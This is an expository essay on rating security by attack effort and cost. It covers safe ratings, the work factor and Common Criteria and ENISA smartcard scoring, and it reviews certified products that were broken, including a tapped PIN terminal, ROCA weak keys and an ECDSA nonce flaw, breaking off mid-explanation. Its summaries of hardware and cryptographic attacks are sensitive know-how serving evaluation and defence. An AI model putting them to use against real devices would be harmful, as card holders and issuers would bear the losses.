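# Measuring security by the effort and cost needed to break it

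## What it means to say how hard a system is to break

One way to describe a system's security is to state how much time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment or money an attacker would need to break it. Cryptographers count the operations that the best known attack on a cipher needs. Laboratories that certify smartcards give points for the difficulty of an attack, and software companies offer rewards to people who report flaws. More recently, testers of AI systems have begun to record how long it takes them to get past a safeguard. Each of these uses a figure for effort or money instead of a yes-or-no verdict, because people usually can't prove that a system is secure, and "insecure" covers both systems that are easy to break and systems that are very hard to break.

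### What a safe rating means

The practice is most settled among makers and buyers of safes. In the United States, the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has people attack sample safes with listed tools and puts each model in a class according to how long it holds out. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687, 2011) sets out the classes. TL stands for "tool", TRTL stands for "torch and tool", and the number gives the minutes, so a TL-30 safe must resist tools for 30 minutes. The clock runs only while a tool touches the safe, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, so a real burglary would last far longer. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* states that two people carry out the TL-30 test. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, the criterion given in Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating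 Classification*.

A TL-30 label therefore means only that testers attacked a sample of the model with a set list of tools and did not get through its door or front within thirty minutes of work.

That statement leaves out many attacks. The plain TL-30 test does not include attacks on the safe's sides, back, top or bottom; only the classes with the suffix X6 do. Some tools are also left out. A UL standard for vault doors, whose scope the vendor Lasting Safe reproduces, has classes from a quarter of an hour to two hours and excludes the burning bar (a thermal lance) and explosives. According to Security Safe Store's summary, a TL-15 safe may have a lock from UL's Group 2 or the stronger Group 1. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) notes that most commercial safes have Group 2 locks or even unrated ones. Someone skilled in "manipulation", which means reading the lock's internal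 state from the feel of the dial, can open such a lock without leaving evidence, and the door's rating in minutes does not measure resistance to this attack. A Group 1 lock should hold off an expert at manipulation for at least twenty hours.

Blaze also argues that a real attack may take less or more time than the rated minutes. A tool or technique unknown at the time of the test could shorten it. It could also take longer, because the testers work in conditions so favourable that a burglar could hardly reproduce them. The US General Services Administration, which rates containers for the federal government, gives some of them zero minutes against forced attack, yet opening one of these in the field may take an hour or longer. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes.

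Time ratings are still useful because the designer of the whole site needs to know how long each part will resist attack. If a safe resists drilling for 30 minutes, and guards and alarms ensure that nobody can drill it undisturbed for longer than that, the arrangement protects against drilling. Each rating applies only to a particular threat. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), which covers buildings and other structures, defines the threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. Adding an attacker or using a better saw would change the time.

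### Why failure rates do not carry over

To rate things that break by accident, engineers count failures over many hours of operation and quote a failure rate. This well-tried method doesn't carry over well to break-ins, because an attacker does not behave like wear and tear.

If a system has a hundred flaws and ordinary use triggers each one about once a century, the system fails roughly once a year. Repairing ninety-nine of the flaws cuts that rate by 99 per cent but may achieve nothing against an attacker, who needs only one way in. The rate of accidental failure is roughly a sum over the flaws, λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ, so each repair lowers it. The effort needed to break in is a minimum over the possible routes, min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where each e includes the work of finding the route. It rises only when somebody closes the one that takes the least effort.

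Attackers can go around a strong defense. CS 161, a computer security course at Berkeley, gives the example of a screen door with an expensive deadbolt, which an intruder can get past by ripping out the screen. According to Blaze, most successful forced attacks on safes go through an unprotected side, and boring through the wall of a bank can cost less than attacking the vault door.

In their classic tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made the same distinction between accident and attack. They observed that a designer can make the chance of accidentally bypassing a mechanism as small as he likes, yet the mechanism may still have little value against someone who bypasses it on purpose. For example, if a program erases a disk only after the operator types a certain ten-letter word, someone typing ten letters at random would hit on the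 word about once in 141 trillion tries. But if the word is in the manual, anyone who wants to erase the disk can look it up.

Attackers also learn. Many safes contain relockers, devices that jam the bolts when they detect an attack such as punching in the lock. Blaze thinks relockers are mainly useful against novices who have never heard of them. An experienced burglar can predict where they sit on a mass-produced safe and avoid setting them off, which is why the makers of some expensive safes place them at random in each unit. Other attackers can then use what one attacker learns. In the physical world this is limited, because each burglar still has to carry a drill to each safe. Software attacks are much less limited, because a person who has worked one out can write it as a program that others can use with little of the original skill.

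Security is therefore what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative requirement, in which the aim is to prevent every unauthorised use. To prove success, one would have to show that one had anticipated every possible threat, and a count of past failures cannot show that.

### Flaws, exploits and assurance

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone violate a system's security. An exploit is a working method or program that uses one or more vulnerabilities. A full chain combines several vulnerabilities to take over a device. A zero-day is a vulnerability or exploit unknown to the people who could fix it. These distinctions matter when measuring effort because finding a flaw, turning it into an exploit and running a finished exploit can take very different amounts of effort.

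Common Criteria (2022), an international standard, calls the product under examination the target of evaluation. The target is a stated set of software, firmware or hardware, perhaps with its manuals. Everything outside it is the operational environment, about which the evaluation may make assumptions. Assurance is justified confidence that the target meets its security claims. It differs from security, so a safe that nobody has tested may be excellent, and a TL-30 safe may be opened in five minutes by a method that the testers did not think of. The standard cautions buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties that the evaluators examined and the methods they used.

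Common Criteria also classifies a flaw according to the attacker the evaluators anticipate. A weakness that an attacker can use in the product's intended environment is an exploitable vulnerability. If only an attacker stronger than the one anticipated there could use it, the weakness is a residual vulnerability, and the product can meet its claims despite the flaw. A residual vulnerability can therefore become exploitable without any change to the product, because attackers have become more capable.

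The opposite problem arises when a product changes but keeps its old certificate. A proposal on Packet Storm, an archive of security material, suggested rating computer products the way UL rates safes. It cited UL's rule that a new version of a safe does not inherit the old version's listing. Under that rule, a software company that releases a new version every month would need a new listing every month.

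### Scores, quantities of work and prices

Several kinds of numbers are used to describe how difficult an attack is, and people who quote them do not always make clear which kind they mean. Some are scores, such as the attack-potential ratings of Common Criteria, where an evaluator judges how demanding an attack is and awards points. The points rank attacks by difficulty, but ten points need not mean twice the effort of five, and the total depends on the evaluator's judgement.

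The work needed to break a system can be measured in guesses, operations or minutes. An analyst can compute it from the design or measure it by carrying out the attack. The computation can go wrong, as it does with combination locks. A dial with 100 marks and a combination of three numbers allow 1,000,000 combinations on paper. Blaze calculates that only between 51,200 and about 242,000 remain in practice, depending on the lock, because the mechanism tolerates small dialling errors and the last number cannot fall in a certain part of the dial. Many manufacturers also advise owners to avoid combinations that do not look random. An owner who follows one typical set of this advice, on a lock with the loosest tolerance that UL permits, chooses from only 22,330 combinations, less than 2.5 per cent of the nominal million. A robotic dialler can try all the usable combinations of most three-number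 locks overnight or over a weekend.

Even this careful count missed an attack. In a later blog post, *Safecracking at the NSA*, Blaze reported that a classified journal of the US National Security Agency had published an analysis of the same locks more than ten years before his own. It pointed to a simple and practical dictionary attack, which tries a prepared list of likely combinations. Blaze had not known about this attack, and nobody outside the agency could have allowed for it in a public rating.

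Prices are the remaining kind of measure. A bug bounty is a standing offer by a vendor or sponsor to pay for reported vulnerabilities, while an exploit broker buys exploits and resells them, usually to governments. Some security economists have proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Prices are useful because somebody has put money behind them, but they also move for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as the number of buyers.

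### Effort, likelihood and loss

None of these numbers measures risk. A rough expression for the loss that an owner should expect is

expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × size of loss.

The effort needed to break a system is relevant to the middle term, but only when combined with an assumption about what the attacker can spend. It is more loosely related to the first term, because a hard target may send burglars elsewhere, or may attract them if they take a heavy door as a sign that there is something valuable behind it. It is unrelated to the third term.

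People who set rules for safes often base the required rating on the possible loss and leave out the likelihood of a burglary. KL Security's *ISOO Notice 2021-01 GSA Black Label Phase Out*, a vendor's summary whose details may not be exact, lists storage rules that require a TL-15 safe or an approved government container for sums between $7,500 and $50,000, and a TL-30 safe or a fire-resistant vault for larger sums. The thresholds are the same in a quiet town as on a street with a burglary every week. That may be sensible, because the chance of a burglary is hard to estimate, but it means that a TL-30 safe is better evidence of how much money its owner keeps than of how likely a burglary is.

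In a textbook chapter on security, Hailperin asks managers to consider how much they spend, how likely a failure is and what its consequences would be. Hailperin compares this with fire insurance, where the insurer has a good estimate in dollars of what a fire would destroy, but the failure of a computer system essential to national security may not be measurable in money at all. Hailperin still defends risk management as the right framework, even when the figures are imperfect.

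Two attacks that take the same effort can do different amounts of harm, depending on whether the owner notices. The safe trade calls an entry surreptitious if it leaves no evidence, covert if only an expert inspection would find the evidence, and forced if the evidence is obvious. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a stolen tactical plan. If its owners know about the theft, they may be able to draw up a different plan, which makes the stolen copy worthless. For classified papers, prompt discovery can matter almost as much as prevention, but a rating in minutes doesn't show whether the owner would notice an attack.

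### The work factor and Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines security by the mechanisms and techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or its information. The definition includes no measure of how hard a system is to break. After eight design principles for protection mechanisms, they add two that analysts of physical security had suggested, though they thought these applied only imperfectly to computers. One is to keep a reliable record of any compromise. The other is the work factor, which means comparing the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker.

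Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. If the attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, and a guess takes five seconds, trying them all takes about 26 days of nonstop typing, and four letters might be adequate. An attacker with a large computer that tries a million passwords a second, which they thought plausible in industrial espionage or military work, can try them all in under half a second. The number of possible passwords is the same in both cases, so judging whether four letters are enough also requires knowing who the attacker is and what resources he has.

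Their doubt concerned the many computer protections that, unlike passwords, offer nothing to guess. For example, if a system correctly checks whether a user may read a file, no number of attempts will let an unauthorized user read it. Systematic attack on such a mechanism may be logically impossible, so the attacker has to wait for a chance hardware failure or search for an error in the implementation. They considered reliable estimates of the length of such a wait or search "very difficult to make." The calculation that works for passwords therefore can't be used to estimate how long it will take to find an unknown bug.

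Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, attributes the doubt about the work factor to the 1970s, when attackers often got in through flaws that did not seem to involve systematic trial and error. He reports that most analysts and developers have since embraced the work factor, and that the field has enough experience with other classes of vulnerability to apply the idea more widely. But he cautions that the figures for different kinds of vulnerability often can't be compared. Guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both searches by trial and error, but they demand very different effort. This matters a good deal if a system is only as strong as its easiest route of attack, because finding that route requires measuring them all in a common unit.

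Blaze, writing eight years before Smith, was more pessimistic about the numbers. He wrote that for most information security mechanisms, the resources an attack would need are either unknown or known only with low confidence, so most systems fall into a category of "unknown security". I think the two accounts are compatible only if we separate how widely practitioners use the work factor, which Smith describes, from how little they can usually calculate with it, which Blaze describes.

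## How Common Criteria scores the effort an attack needs

Common Criteria offers a practical answer to Smith's problem of how to compare the effort of guessing a key with the effort of finding a vulnerable server. Evaluators give every attack points from the same table and add them up, so a laser attack on a chip and a run of guesses at a PIN get scores on one scale.

A developer who wants a Common Criteria certificate writes a security target, a document that states what the product protects and which threats it should withstand. An independent laboratory examines the product, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. National authorities oversee the certification schemes, and the participating states have an arrangement for recognizing one another's certificates. The European Union has its own scheme, EUCC, which uses the same standard and adds detailed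 rules for particular kinds of product. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes these rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) lists the versions that apply to new certifications.

TrustCB's *EUCC certificates* lists two secure chips from NXP, with certificates dated 16 January 2026 and the entry "EAL5 + AVA_VAN.5". EAL5 is a package of requirements on design documents, testing and other matters. AVA_VAN.5 is the top level of the vulnerability analysis, the stage where the points are used. The points may gain more legal weight through a draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026). It covers chips that should resist attackers at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, and makers could use it to show compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience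 Act.

### Five factors and five levels

Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), scores an attack on five factors. Elapsed time covers spotting the possible flaw, developing a method and carrying it out. Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and how to devise new attacks.

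Knowledge of the target means inside information about the product. The developer shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access and how many samples the attack uses up. It counts as easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and as difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. Standard equipment includes debuggers and downloaded scripts. Specialised equipment takes some effort to get, and the manual's examples include hundreds of PCs linked over the Internet. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive.

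| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to the fourth (13) and 2 more for each of the next two (17); longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not exploitable |
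| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The total falls into one of five bands, which decide the AVA_VAN levels that the product can still claim after the attack has succeeded.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product meets | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
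| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | none |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 assume the same Basic attacker but require different searches. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator looks through public sources for known weaknesses, and at AVA_VAN.2 he adds an unstructured analysis. At AVA_VAN.3 he concentrates on the parts of the design evidence that raised concerns. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 he works through all the evidence using a method set out in advance. A higher level therefore means a more thorough search and, above level 2, a stronger assumed attacker. A product can reach a high level because attacking it takes a lot of effort or because the search missed an easier attack. Only what happens to products after certification can help distinguish these cases.

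To reach a verdict, the evaluator lists attack scenarios, estimates a score for each and runs penetration tests where the paper analysis needs checking. Only successful attacks count against the product, and one is enough to fail it. The manual's example is a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 and falls to an attack worth 21 points. The rule is a version of the minimum over routes from the previous section:

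resistance = min over successful attacks of (time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment).

The minimum score covers only the attacks that the evaluator thought of. The evaluator also has to consider combinations of attacks, because one vulnerability may make another easier to exploit, and several flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easy to exploit together.

Developers also use this table to choose which AVA_VAN level to claim. They score every attack that the product must withstand, take the highest score and claim at least that much resistance. If the highest score is in the Moderate range, they can claim AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

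Attacks above the claimed level are residual vulnerabilities, and a buyer may never hear of most of them. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, requires laboratories to report only those in the next band up. In an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2, that means attacks of Enhanced-Basic potential. CSEC's reason is that evaluators usually won't recognise the more demanding ones as vulnerabilities. It also requires a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days have passed between the last search and the final version of the report, which suggests how quickly this kind of evidence goes out of date.

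Common Criteria defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. Motivation matters because a rich and skilled attacker who does not care about the target will not put much into attacking it. But according to the manual, it is difficult to turn motivation into a probability of attack except at the extremes. The developer instead considers motivation when choosing the level.

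### A PIN scored by the manual

One worked example in the manual shows how much judgement even a simple case needs. Users choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after removing the seven rising and seven falling runs. The terminal locks for an hour after a sixth wrong entry, but the count of failures resets after five minutes, so an attacker can avoid the lock by making five attempts every five minutes. Guessing the number this way takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours.

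According to the manual, a layman with easy access, standard equipment and no inside knowledge can carry out this attack within days, and the attack scores 1 point. The manual's own table seems to give 2 points, one for taking between a day and a week and one for easy access. But the manual defines easy access as less than a day, so 42 hours at a terminal should count as moderate access, which raises the total to 5. The example also states that nobody controls access to the terminals, so access may be unlimited, which would bring the total back to 1. The manual then places a score of 1 below Basic, although its table of bands starts Basic at 0.

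These disagreements don't change the verdict, since any total under 10 fails every level. Near the edge of a band, though, they could decide whether a product gets its certificate. The manual warns that the values in its tables are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It also lets evaluators choose a value between two rows when a case falls close to a boundary.

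### Smartcards: finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators have made the largest adjustment to the general table, which gives one score for the whole attack. A bank that issues millions of cards wants to know both how hard it was to work out the attack the first time and how hard it is to repeat on another card once somebody has published the instructions. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) therefore scores these two phases separately and adds the scores.

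In the first phase, identification, an attacker creates the attack and shows that it works. This phase ends with a script that describes the attack step by step, including details such as where on the chip to aim and when. In the second phase, exploitation, a different attacker follows the script on another card. ENISA calls this sharing of the script a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

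Identification and exploitation points stand on either side of the stroke in this table.

| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; a day 1/3; a week 2/4; a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; a still more closely held grade, critical+, 9/not practical |
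| Access to samples | under 10 samples 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Access to samples replaces the window of opportunity, because an attacker can take cards home and work on them undisturbed. The attacker is limited instead by the number of cards they destroy or need to measure. Equipment is rated mainly by its purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. An ordinary oscilloscope or a high-end graphics card is standard, a high-end laser workstation is specialised, and a top-grade focused ion beam, which can cut and rejoin wires inside a chip, is bespoke. ENISA cautions that the price of a machine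 is not the cost of the attack, since attackers can sometimes rent one.

Time counts for more in exploitation than in identification. A day spent working out an attack scores 1 point, and a day spent repeating it scores 3. ENISA doesn't explain the weighting, but it makes sense if the concern is mass fraud, because an attacker works out the attack once but has to repeat it for every card.

The bands are also different, and so is the meaning of their names.

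| Total | The card resists attackers with this potential | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | no rating | none |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The general table names each rating after the attacker who can carry out the attack, while the smartcard table names it after the strongest attacker the card keeps out. A product rated "High" therefore fails AVA_VAN.5 under the general table but passes under the smartcard table.

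### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory fires a laser at a card's chip while the chip is encrypting something. The light causes an error, and the evaluator works out the secret key by comparing faulty results with a correct one. The hard part is finding the right spot and moment. An expert needs a few weeks, a laser workstation, a handful of cards and a technical document the manufacturer supplies under a non-disclosure agreement. Once the expert has written a script for the attack, a proficient operator with the same kind of workstation can recover the key from another card within a day.

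| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a month | 3 | under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | expert | 5 | proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | restricted | 2 | public | 0 |
| Access to samples | under ten | 0 | under ten | 0 |
| Equipment | specialised | 3 | specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The manufacturer's document adds nothing to the score in the second phase because the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs from it. The workstation counts in both phases because the second attacker needs one too.

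The sum is 22, so the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers. It meets AVA_VAN.3 but fails AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, the top level, for which it would need nine more points. One way to gain points is to slow down each repetition of the attack. If a countermeasure stretched exploitation from under a day to a few weeks, without making the expert's original discovery any harder, the score for exploitation time would rise from 3 to 6, and the total of 25 would meet AVA_VAN.4.

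A single judgement can change the result. If the evaluator decided that a proficient person could have found the attack, identification would lose three points and the total would fall to 19, which fails AVA_VAN.3. ENISA leaves such cases to the laboratory but suggests, for instance, that an attacker may count as proficient if the procedure he needs differs only insignificantly from an available one.

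Under the general table the same attack would score about 17 if anybody can obtain the cards: 4 for a month, 6 for an expert, 3 for restricted knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment. The card would again meet AVA_VAN.3 and no higher. This agreement depends on the rating for access. If an evaluator rated access as moderate, the total would be 21 and the card would meet AVA_VAN.4.

### When an attack is not practical

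The smartcard table has an asterisk instead of points for the rating "not practical", which covers attacks that are possible but of no use to anybody. If one factor gets this rating, the card counts as resisting High attackers on that attack path, however easy the other factors are.

How long an attack can take and still be worthwhile depends on what the attacker gains. ENISA compares two cards. One holds only its own keys, and the issuer deactivates them within days of hearing that the card is lost, so an attack that takes a week is worthless. The other holds keys that the whole system shares, and extracting those may be worth even a year's work. If an evaluator needs a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards.

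If n cards are in production, identification becomes impractical at 2,000 samples or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower. Exploitation becomes impractical at the lower of 500 samples and n/(1 + (log n)³). For a run of 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation.

A system-wide key can also lower the score. If the first attack reveals a master key common to all the cards, exploitation earns no points, because the script already includes the key. The card then fails at AVA_VAN.5 unless identification alone scores at least 31 points.

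### Open samples and the minimum rule

A laboratory has less time than a determined attacker, so the developer may give it help that an attacker would not get. An open sample is a card on which evaluators can run their own test software and bypass some of the countermeasures. They can scan its chip for weak spots without triggering defences that would disable it, then return to the real card with a much better idea of which spots to target. A sample with known secrets lets evaluators set the key or PIN themselves, so they can tell at once whether a measurement has revealed the right value.

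The evaluator makes two calculations to allow for this help. One estimates the score for an attacker without special samples. The other scores the evaluator's actual work and adds points for obtaining the samples, since an attacker might steal them or collude with an insider. The final score is the lower of the two.

Suppose that the laser attack is aimed at a tougher card and that, without open samples, identification takes more than a month (5) and between 30 and 100 cards (2), again with an expert (5), restricted knowledge (2) and specialised equipment (3). Identification then scores 17, and exploitation adds 9 for a total of 26, enough for AVA_VAN.4. With open samples that the developer hands out under a non-disclosure agreement (2), identification takes under a month (3) and fewer than ten cards (0), so it scores 15 and the whole attack scores 24. Under the minimum rule, the evaluator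 must use the lower total because an attacker would take the easier route, so the card meets only AVA_VAN.3.

As an exception, the evaluator discards the second calculation and counts the attack as not practical if it is not practical without the special samples, those samples are not publicly available, and the developer formally declares that cards in use do not offer the same function. The exception therefore relies heavily on the developer's declaration. Developers must also consider "sibling products", similar cards on the market with fewer protections, which an attacker could use in place of an open sample.

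### Time limits, disputes and old techniques

ENISA expects the testing of a new chip for AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. If the product builds on a chip that already has a certificate, one to three person-months should be enough. Laboratories may deviate from these estimates but must give the certification body a reason.

The time in the score is the time an attacker would need, which may be longer than the evaluator worked. The evaluator may stop after recovering part of a key and extrapolate the time for the whole key. The row for more than four months exists only for such cases, and the evaluator can use it only if measurements, rather than intuition or a lucky success, show how the time scales. An evaluator with three person-months for testing cannot rate an attack that would take a skilled team a year to discover and for which there are no measurements to extrapolate from.

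The developer can also challenge the score before certification. The evaluator justifies each value in his report, and the two discuss any disagreement with the certification body, which decides if they can't agree. If the developer disputes a soundly argued extrapolation, extra testing is required, and it can't replace the attacks already planned.

A card's score can also fall as attack techniques become established. If an attack requires a new technique, the time and expertise spent developing it count toward the score at first. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA's version is based, calls a technique "mature" once the certification bodies agree that those points should no longer be given. The reasoning is that later attackers can use the technique without developing it themselves.

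Suppose the expert in the worked example spent much of the month inventing the technique. Once the technique matures, a proficient person might need less than a week to apply it to the card. The identification score would fall from 13 to 9 and the total from 22 to 18, so the card would meet AVA_VAN.2 but fail AVA_VAN.3.

Laboratories learn some techniques before the public does. ENISA tells them to rate an attack as if outsiders had carried it out, so a method that only the laboratory knows still adds points to the score. The score therefore depends on what the certification bodies believe outsiders know, and they can't observe criminals or intelligence agencies directly.

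### What adding the points assumes

The levels within each factor are ordinal. An expert is more skilled than a proficient person, but the definitions don't specify how much more. When evaluators add the points, they treat the levels as amounts of a common quantity that can be exchanged at fixed rates. In the general table, gaining restricted information, becoming proficient, and each extra month of work between the first month and the fourth all add 3 points. The scoring treats these as equal obstacles for every attacker and every product, but someone who works for one of the manufacturer's customers may already have the restricted documents.

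Very different attacks can have the same total. A layman who works for more than six months with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment scores 19. An expert (6) with sensitive design information (7), specialised equipment (4) and easy access (1) who finishes within a week (1) also scores 19. Buyers who worry about hobbyists or insiders would want to know which of these attacks the evaluator found. However, Common Criteria allows the author of a security target to specify the level of each factor that attackers are assumed to have, which preserves information that is lost in the total.

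Addition also ignores the connections between factors. The manual states that they are not independent and that expertise or equipment may substitute for time. A sum allows for substitution, but it can mislead when two difficulties tend to occur together. If one person in ten had the expertise for an attack and one in ten had the equipment, and the two were unrelated, one in a hundred would have both. But most people who own an ion beam can use it, so counting both factors in full overstates how rare the attacker is. Factors may also fall together when somebody releases a free tool that requires little skill, and AI tools could have the same effect.

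The spacing of the points is inconsistent too. In the general table, each extra month between one and four months adds 3 points, so points rise in proportion to time. For identification in the smartcard table, the steps from an hour to a day, a week and a month add 1 point each. This is closer to a logarithmic scale, on which each point multiplies the time. Adding points makes sense on either scale, but it means adding effort on the first and multiplying difficulty on the second, and neither table sticks to one meaning. In the general table, six months scores 17 points, enough for AVA_VAN.3 without any skill or equipment. In the smartcard table, more than four months in both phases scores 16, which reaches only AVA_VAN.2.

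A third table, in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers larger devices such as payment terminals. It gives an expert 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 for smartcards. Evaluators may not score each step of an attack and add the results, because the same expert and the same tools would count several times. Instead, they add up the hours over all the steps but score only the highest level of expertise that any step needs. Hours when a machine runs unattended count for a third, because a computer can work all day and a person works eight hours.

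A pass-or-fail decision only needs a table that puts attacks on the right side of a few thresholds, not a true measure of effort. The smartcard table works reasonably well for this, since the same community of laboratories and manufacturers applies it to similar products and revises it as equipment gets cheaper. It is a much weaker basis for comparing a smartcard's total of 31 with a payment terminal's total of 31. Even within one table, a total is more informative when it is reported with the five or six ratings behind it and the date the evaluator made them.

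## What happened to certified products after certification

Researchers have documented a few failures of certified products in enough detail to compare the effort that breaking each product was supposed to take with the effort someone actually spent. These famous failures can't show how often certification fails, so it also helps to study large numbers of certified products.

### A paperclip and a $25,000 requirement

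When a customer pays by chip card in a shop, the terminal takes the PIN and passes it to the card for checking. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two of the most common terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, bought online for under $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which required either that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a PIN-stealing bug cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours or trigger detection. The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, described as a Common Criteria evaluation.

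Many of the protections worked. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening and a layer of fine wiring that detected drilling from behind. But the card and the terminal exchanged the PIN and the card details without encryption, and those details were enough to make a working magnetic-strip copy of the card. The Ingenico's rear compartment for optional expansion cards gave access to the circuit board, and a bent paperclip pushed through a hole there reached the data line. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushed in a 4 cm needle. With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. They repeated the attack in a London shop, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN.

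Drimer and colleagues cite a survey, done mostly in 2005 with the cooperation of Ingenico engineers, that had already described this class of weakness. They do not date the flaw itself, but the terminals still had it when the researchers notified the makers in November 2007.

The researchers also asked who had approved the Ingenico terminal. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency and national certification body, replied that it was "evaluated" under Common Criteria but not "certified". APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory that it refused to name, so no certification body had checked the work. The case is therefore weak evidence against Common Criteria certification, but good evidence that buyers could not tell "evaluated" from "certified". APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use, arguing that tampering was harder than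 the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods. Criminals may have had simpler methods, but Visa's requirement was about how much the attack should cost, not how likely it was.

### Chips that generated weak keys

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, reported that a widely used library from the chip maker Infineon constructed its primes with far too little randomness. The flaw became known as ROCA.

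An attacker could use the pattern in the primes to factor the public key without touching the card. Nemec and colleagues estimated that this would take one processor core under three months for a 1024-bit key and under 100 years for a 2048-bit key in the worst case, and half as long on average. Many machines can share the work, so a thousand cores would break a 2048-bit key in about 18 days on average, far less time than breaking a sound key of that length should take. The weak keys also have a fingerprint that an ordinary laptop can check in microseconds, so an attacker could quickly find them in a large collection. The researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. According to *Public disclosure*, a notice from their research group, CRoCS, these included chips made as early as 2012, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years.

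The chips held certificates at the top level. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) traced two affected products to German certificates for Infineon chips that contained the flawed version of the library. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) also lists one of these certificates, from 2012, and puts the evaluations of such chips at AVA_VAN.5.

Those who relied on the chips had trouble learning that they were affected. In June 2017 an Austrian e-health provider warned all EU members, but the warning listed two products from the company that had built on the chip and did not mention Infineon. Estonia's national identity card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with the card. *ROCA* (2017), a personal blog post on anarc.at, reports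 that the authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began issuing new digital certificates for them, and that officials said they had found no evidence of identity theft.

### Eighty evaluations of one library

Roche, who works at the French security firm NinjaLab, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for longer. It affects Infineon's implementation of ECDSA, a method for signing messages, and he demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. For each signature the chip picks a random secret number k, derives a public value r from it, and computes

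s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange this to get the key, d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

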